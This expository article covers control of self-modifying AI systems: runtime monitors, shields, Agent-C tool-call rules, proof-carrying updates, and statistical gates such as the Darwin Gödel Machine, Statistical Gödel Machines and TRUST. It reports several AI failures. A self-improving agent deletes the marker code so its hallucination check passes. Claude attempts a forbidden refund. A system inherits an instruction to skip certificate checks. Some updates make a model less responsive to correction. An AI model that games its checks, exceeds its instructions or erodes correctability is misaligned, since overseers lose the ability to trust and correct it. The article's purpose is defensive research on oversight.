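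The theorems don't show how many useful changes a checker would reject. Their proofs use programs contrived so that whether they have the property being checked depends on whether some other computation halts, and a developer could reasonably refuse any update built like that. The type checkers in many programming languages are a more encouraging comparison. They reject any program they can't show to be free of certain errors, such as adding a number to a word. Some of the rejected programs would have run correctly, but programmers can usually rewrite them in a form the checker accepts.

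A self-modifying system could do the same. If it can't prove that a change preserves its goal, it can look for a different version that comes with a proof, or skip the change. Computability theory allows such designs, including the Gödel machine and the fixed verifier with a changing suggester, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find enough provable changes to be worth building.

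## What can be guaranteed while a system keeps changing?

Some AI agents already rewrite their own code or instructions, so controlling a system that changes is a practical need. Engineers have several methods for this, and most don't need a proof of every change. Each method keeps one component fixed, such as a monitor, an override or an acceptance test, and lets the rest of the system change.

### Monitoring a running system

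Runtime verification checks only the trace a system is currently producing, whereas an ordinary proof covers every trace the system could produce. A program called a monitor reads each new state and reports whether the trace has violated a temporal formula. The monitor doesn't need the controller's code or weights, so it works the same way after the controller changes.

Software can automatically build a monitor from a formula. For "a level below 7 reaches 7 within two steps", the monitor only has to count consecutive readings below 7. The count resets when the level reaches 7, and a third consecutive low reading is a violation.

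After each state, a monitor gives one of three verdicts:

- Satisfied: every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula.
- Violated: every possible continuation breaks the formula.
- Undecided: some continuations satisfy it and others break it.

| Formula | When is it satisfied? | When is it violated? |
|---|---|---|
| Always (5 ≤ level ≤ 9) | Never | When the level leaves the range |
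| Eventually level ≥ 7 | When the level reaches 7 | Never |
| The valve stays open until the level reaches 7 | When the level reaches 7 | When the valve closes too early |
| Always (if level < 7, then eventually level ≥ 7) | Never | Never |

A monitor can never report that a pure liveness property is violated, because the good thing could still happen later. It can't report that the formula in the last row is satisfied either, because the tank might run low tomorrow and stay low. The monitor for that formula would report "undecided" forever.

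AI agents usually work in sessions that end, so a monitor can decide at the end of a session whether the agent followed a rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system that monitors an agent's tool calls, the requests by which it acts on other software. If a rule requires a certain response after every trigger, the system treats the rule as still active while a response is due, because the agent may yet respond. If the session ends first, the agent has failed. The system can block a call that permanently breaks a rule, but it can't block an omission that the agent still has time to correct.

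Each of their rules also includes an assumption about the environment, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. The monitor can therefore distinguish a false assumption from a fault in the agent.

Some requirements don't fit a simple temporal formula. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, gives one example, a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window. Ordinary temporal logic has no arithmetic for such rates, so engineers need a richer language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes signal temporal logic, which measures how far a system is from breaking a formula. A tank at 6 litres would score 1 on the level bound, because it is 1 litre from the nearest limit.

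### A shield for the tank

A monitor that reports a level of 10 litres is too late to prevent it. A shield prevents such violations by overriding any action that would break a stated safety property. For the tank, with levels in whole litres, it needs two rules:

- At 8 litres or more, force the valve closed.
- At 5 litres or less, force the valve open.

At 6 or 7 litres, the controller can do what it likes. The familiar proof by induction now has three cases:

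1. At 5 litres the valve is open, so the next level is 6 or 7.
2. At 6 or 7 litres, the next level is between 7 and 9 if the valve is open and between 5 and 7 if it is closed.
3. At 8 or 9 litres the valve is closed, so the next level is between 7 and 9.

The proof doesn't depend on how the controller works, so the level stays between 5 and 9 whether the controller is a neural network, a program that rewrites itself every night, or a coin toss. This shield also interferes as little as possible, overriding the controller only when the controller's chosen action could take the level out of range.

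The tank is an easy case because a safe action exists at every level in the range. A shield for a car would have to brake well before the wall, since close to the wall no action can stop the car in time.

The shield still depends on the assumptions about the environment. If the level could be 5.5 litres, the controller could leave the valve closed and the level could fall to 4.5. The engineers would then need a shield that forces the valve open below 6 litres and closed above 7. If the sensor sticks at 5, the shield forces the valve open at every step and the tank overflows, even if the controller detects the fault and tries to close the valve.

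A shield also protects only the property that its designers wrote down. It can keep the level between 5 and 9 litres even if the water is dirty. The refilling goal can fail too. If users draw 1 litre at every step and the controller closes the valve whenever it has the choice, the level alternates between 5 and 6 litres forever. The engineers could add the two-step deadline for reaching 7 litres, but this stronger guarantee would leave the controller less freedom. The shield would have to force the valve open at 6 litres as well, so the controller would have a choice only at 7.

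### Rules for language-model agents

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a similar protection for agents that use tools. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions. For example, a shop's customer service agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer.

Agent-C keeps a record of past tool calls and checks each new one before it runs. It translates the rules into logical formulas, and an automatic solver determines whether the call would break a rule. If so, Agent-C makes the language model generate a different call. If the model's word probabilities are available, Agent-C can interrupt the model partway through generating a call and have it regenerate only the part that breaks a rule.

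The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Conformance is the share of cases in which the agent followed the rules, and task success counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking them.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Task success without Agent-C | Task success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
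| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

The 100% figure measures conformance to the formal rules, which may differ from the shop's policy. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the formal condition Kamath and colleagues give in their paper accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless other software checks who owns the card, a refund to a thief's gift card would pass.

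### Updates that carry proofs

A gate controls which changes to a system take effect, whereas monitors and shields control what the system does. The strictest gate requires every update to come with a proof that the new version meets the specification. A small program checks the proof and rejects the update if any step is wrong. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s for programs from untrusted sources.

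An update to the tank's controller could be a table that says whether the valve is open at each level from 5 to 9. Its proof would have ten cases, one for each combination of a level and an amount the users might draw. A valid proof exists for the table "open at 6 or less" but not for the mistyped "open at 8 or less".

The proof must also cover the moment of the change. Suppose a new controller opens the valve at 6 or 7 and closes it at every other level, including 5. If the level starts between 6 and 9, it never falls to 5 under this controller, so the supplier can prove that it stays in bounds. But if the engineers install the controller when the tank is at 5 litres, the valve stays closed and the level can fall to 4. The gate should therefore require a proof that covers every level at which the old controller might be replaced. If it does, the bound holds through any number of updates.

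This guarantee holds only as long as updates cannot change the checker or the specification. An update that replaced "9" with "90" in the specification could come with a valid proof that the level stays between 5 and 90. An update to the checker could make it accept everything. The engineers therefore need to keep both outside the part of the system that updates can modify, and control access to them separately.

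Nobody can yet prove that a change to a large language model preserves a goal such as helpfulness, so researchers deciding whether to accept a change rely on experiments.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine changed itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a benchmark, arguing that proving the value of most changes is impossible in practice. For example, giving a programming agent a new testing tool might help or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

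Their system starts with one programming agent, made up of a fixed language model and some Python code that tells the model how to work. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have that agent study records of its own test results, propose an improvement and write it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
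4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20%. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

The archive also keeps agents that score worse than their parents, since a weak agent can have strong descendants. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two drops in score. The design is therefore a search method and guarantees nothing about any particular change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent's potential based on all of its descendants.

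One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments shows why a gate has to protect its evidence as well as its checker. Their language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code record special markers whenever it used a tool, then searched the model's text for imitations of them. They hid the checker from the agents. One agent was instructed not to change the markers, but it removed the code that recorded them and got a perfect score after only two modifications. The checker still worked correctly, but it no longer had anything to detect.

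### A limit on lucky changes

A benchmark gate can also accept a change that scored higher only by chance. If a new version of an agent is exactly as good as the old one, it will still score higher on a random set of 200 tasks nearly half the time. A gate that accepts every higher score will let through many versions that are only as good as the old one, and some that are worse.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance that a gate ever makes this mistake. The system may choose a candidate in any way it likes. The gate then freezes the candidate, compares it with the current version on fresh data, and accepts it only if a statistical test supports a real improvement. If the overall limit is δ, the k-th test may have an error probability of at most:

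α<sub>k</sub> = δ / (k(k + 1))

For a δ of 5%, the limits are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, which add up to 5% over infinitely many tests. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the gate has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement.

However, later tests require stronger evidence. In one simulated setting, a test with a 5% error limit accepted a modest real improvement 28.7% of the time, but only 4.6% of the time with the limit for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues also prove that such a gate will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes if the strength of the evidence from any one test is capped. A gate that requires proofs is not restricted in this way, because a correct proof uses none of the error allowance.

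They tried the gate on a program that calculates areas under curves. A gate that relied on a quick screening test accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Their gate never did, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that applied a 5% limit to every test also made no errors in this experiment, with fewer comparisons than theirs. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for careful testing than for a lifetime limit.

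Their guarantee also requires what they call a protected verification layer. The system must not be able to change the evaluator, the test, access to test data, or the record of how much of the error allowance remains. Restarting the program must not reset that record.

### TRUST and the false evolution rate

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, consider a lifetime limit on any error too strict. Their gate, TRUST, tolerates some bad updates if they are a small share of the total. Let F be the number of accepted updates that lower the system's true average score by ε or more, and R the number of all accepted updates. The false evolution rate is the expected value of:

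F / max(R, 1)

The "max" sets the fraction to zero when the gate accepts nothing. The designers choose a limit q, and TRUST keeps the rate at or below q.

For each candidate, TRUST starts with an evidence score of 1 and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks. Roughly, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 when the new version does no worse than the tolerance ε allows, and by a number below 1 when it does worse. For an unacceptable update, the expected score never exceeds 1, so the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. TRUST accepts an update when the score passes a threshold that depends on how much of the error allowance is left. A language model divides the allowance among the candidates, but the guarantee holds even if it divides it badly.

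Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a greedy gate that accepts any update with a higher score, using three benchmarks and two language models, with 30 rounds per run. On average, 45.59% of the updates that the greedy gate accepted brought no real improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The reported averages and errors imply that all of TRUST's mistakes came from two of its 30 runs.

The proved guarantee is much weaker than this result. The 2.78% counts every accepted update that failed to improve the system. With the experiment's settings, the theorem guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates lower the score by 10 percentage points or more. Candidates can become adapted to test tasks that the gate has used before, which makes them look better than they are. TRUST subtracts a correction for this. The theorem assumes that the correction is large enough, but the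 researchers have no method for finding the right size from data.

Because TRUST was cautious, it accepted only about 11% to 21% of the updates that were real improvements, while the greedy gate accepted 38% to 60%. TRUST's final gain was still slightly higher on average, because it lost little of what it had gained.

The tolerance also allows gradual decline. Five updates that each lowered a score by 9 points would take it from 80% to 35%, and none would count as false evolution. Wu and colleagues note that researchers who study updates to medical software call this "bio-creep". Scores hardly declined in the TRUST experiments, where the average largest drop was under 0.05 points.

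| Gate | What a change needs | What the gate guarantees if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying updates | A proof that the new version meets the specification | Every version meets the specification |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code that runs and can still edit code | Nothing about the change |
| Statistical Gödel Machines | Strong evidence of a real improvement | At most a δ chance of ever accepting a non-improving change |
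| TRUST | Strong evidence that any loss is below ε | An expected share of at most q for updates that lose ε or more |

### When the score leaves something out

The statistical gates preserve a measured score, so any flaw in the score is also a flaw in what they guarantee. If a benchmark measures task completion but not safety, an update that completes more tasks by unsafe means will pass even a perfect test.

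*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studied agents that save skills from past tasks and reuse them. Learning this way made the agents more useful in 15 of 21 settings but increased the harm they did on malicious tasks in 17. A saved skill can contain both a useful procedure and an unsafe step.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), three language models trained themselves for 500 steps without safety constraints, and the share of harmful requests they refused fell by about 25 percentage points. Such results don't always show that self-improvement was the cause. *SEABench* (2026) criticises an earlier study for comparing changed and unchanged agents without ruling out chance or other explanations.

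Flaws can also remain after the benchmark that caused them is replaced. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system that edits its own improvement procedure. Some benchmark tasks involved websites whose security certificates were not issued by a recognised authority, so the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

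Testing a change on more than the failure it was meant to fix can catch damage elsewhere. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent write new rules for itself after a failure. An external gate replays the failed task and up to two protected cases in which the agent had previously done well on some measure. The gate rejected 383 rules on this evidence. Of these, 211 had fixed the original failure but made the agent worse at something that used to work, so a gate that replayed only the failed task would have accepted them. The researchers acknowledge that their gate can't detect damage to behaviour it never recorded, and they assume that the agent isn't trying to get around it.

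Measures of alignment can shift over repeated updates. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had a small language model work on 189 tasks through up to 20 cycles of improvement. Their "goal drift index" combined changes in the meaning, statistics, structure and vocabulary of the model's answers. The index tended to rise in 68 tasks and stayed level or fell in the other 121.

The model never broke the researchers' constraints on programming and mathematics, but it broke them 170 times on questions that test truthfulness, mostly by making things up or sounding too certain. A program can check whether code has valid syntax much more easily than whether a claim is true. The index is an indirect measure of a goal, since a corrected answer also differs from the original in meaning and wording. The paper's figures also need caution, because the paper reports in one place that 27.5% of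 tasks settled down before the last cycle and in another that 91.5% did.

### Changing beyond what the data can support

A system that scores well can still change so much that its test results stop predicting how it will do on new cases. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) proved when this can happen in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Their result uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of prediction rules is. It is the largest number of examples for which the family can fit every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels.

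Suppose a system classifies points on a line by whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. Polynomials of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 points. If the system has 20 examples and keeps raising the degree to fit them better, it can fit them all perfectly by degree 19, even if someone chose the labels by tossing a coin. Its perfect score on those examples is therefore no evidence that it will classify the next point correctly.

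According to the theorem, a self-modifying system can learn reliably from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all rules it could reach through its own modifications has finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough, because the system also uses the data to choose between versions.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that accepts a change only if the error on separate validation data falls by a set margin and the new version belongs to a family of limited flexibility that the designers fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least some amount τ. This also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best possible error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

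The theorem assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source. It covers even the worst possible source, so it doesn't show that a particular system will fail when it grows. Large neural networks often do well on new data even when they are flexible enough to memorise their training examples. The guarantee also requires the gate to stay fixed or to change only in ways that preserve the limit. A system that gains from more flexibility has a reason to weaken the gate, and any second gate guarding the first needs protection too. The researchers don't claim to have solved this regress.

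In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same researchers argue that a gate should also preserve people's ability to correct the system (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). They point out that a system can keep behaving well while its updates make it less responsive to correction, and they propose testing how strongly an updated system reacts to a batch of corrections. For example, an update might leave the tank's controller keeping the level between 5 and 9 litres but make it ignore new instructions from the council. A monitor on the water level would not detect this, and the council would discover it only when it asked for the tank to be drained.
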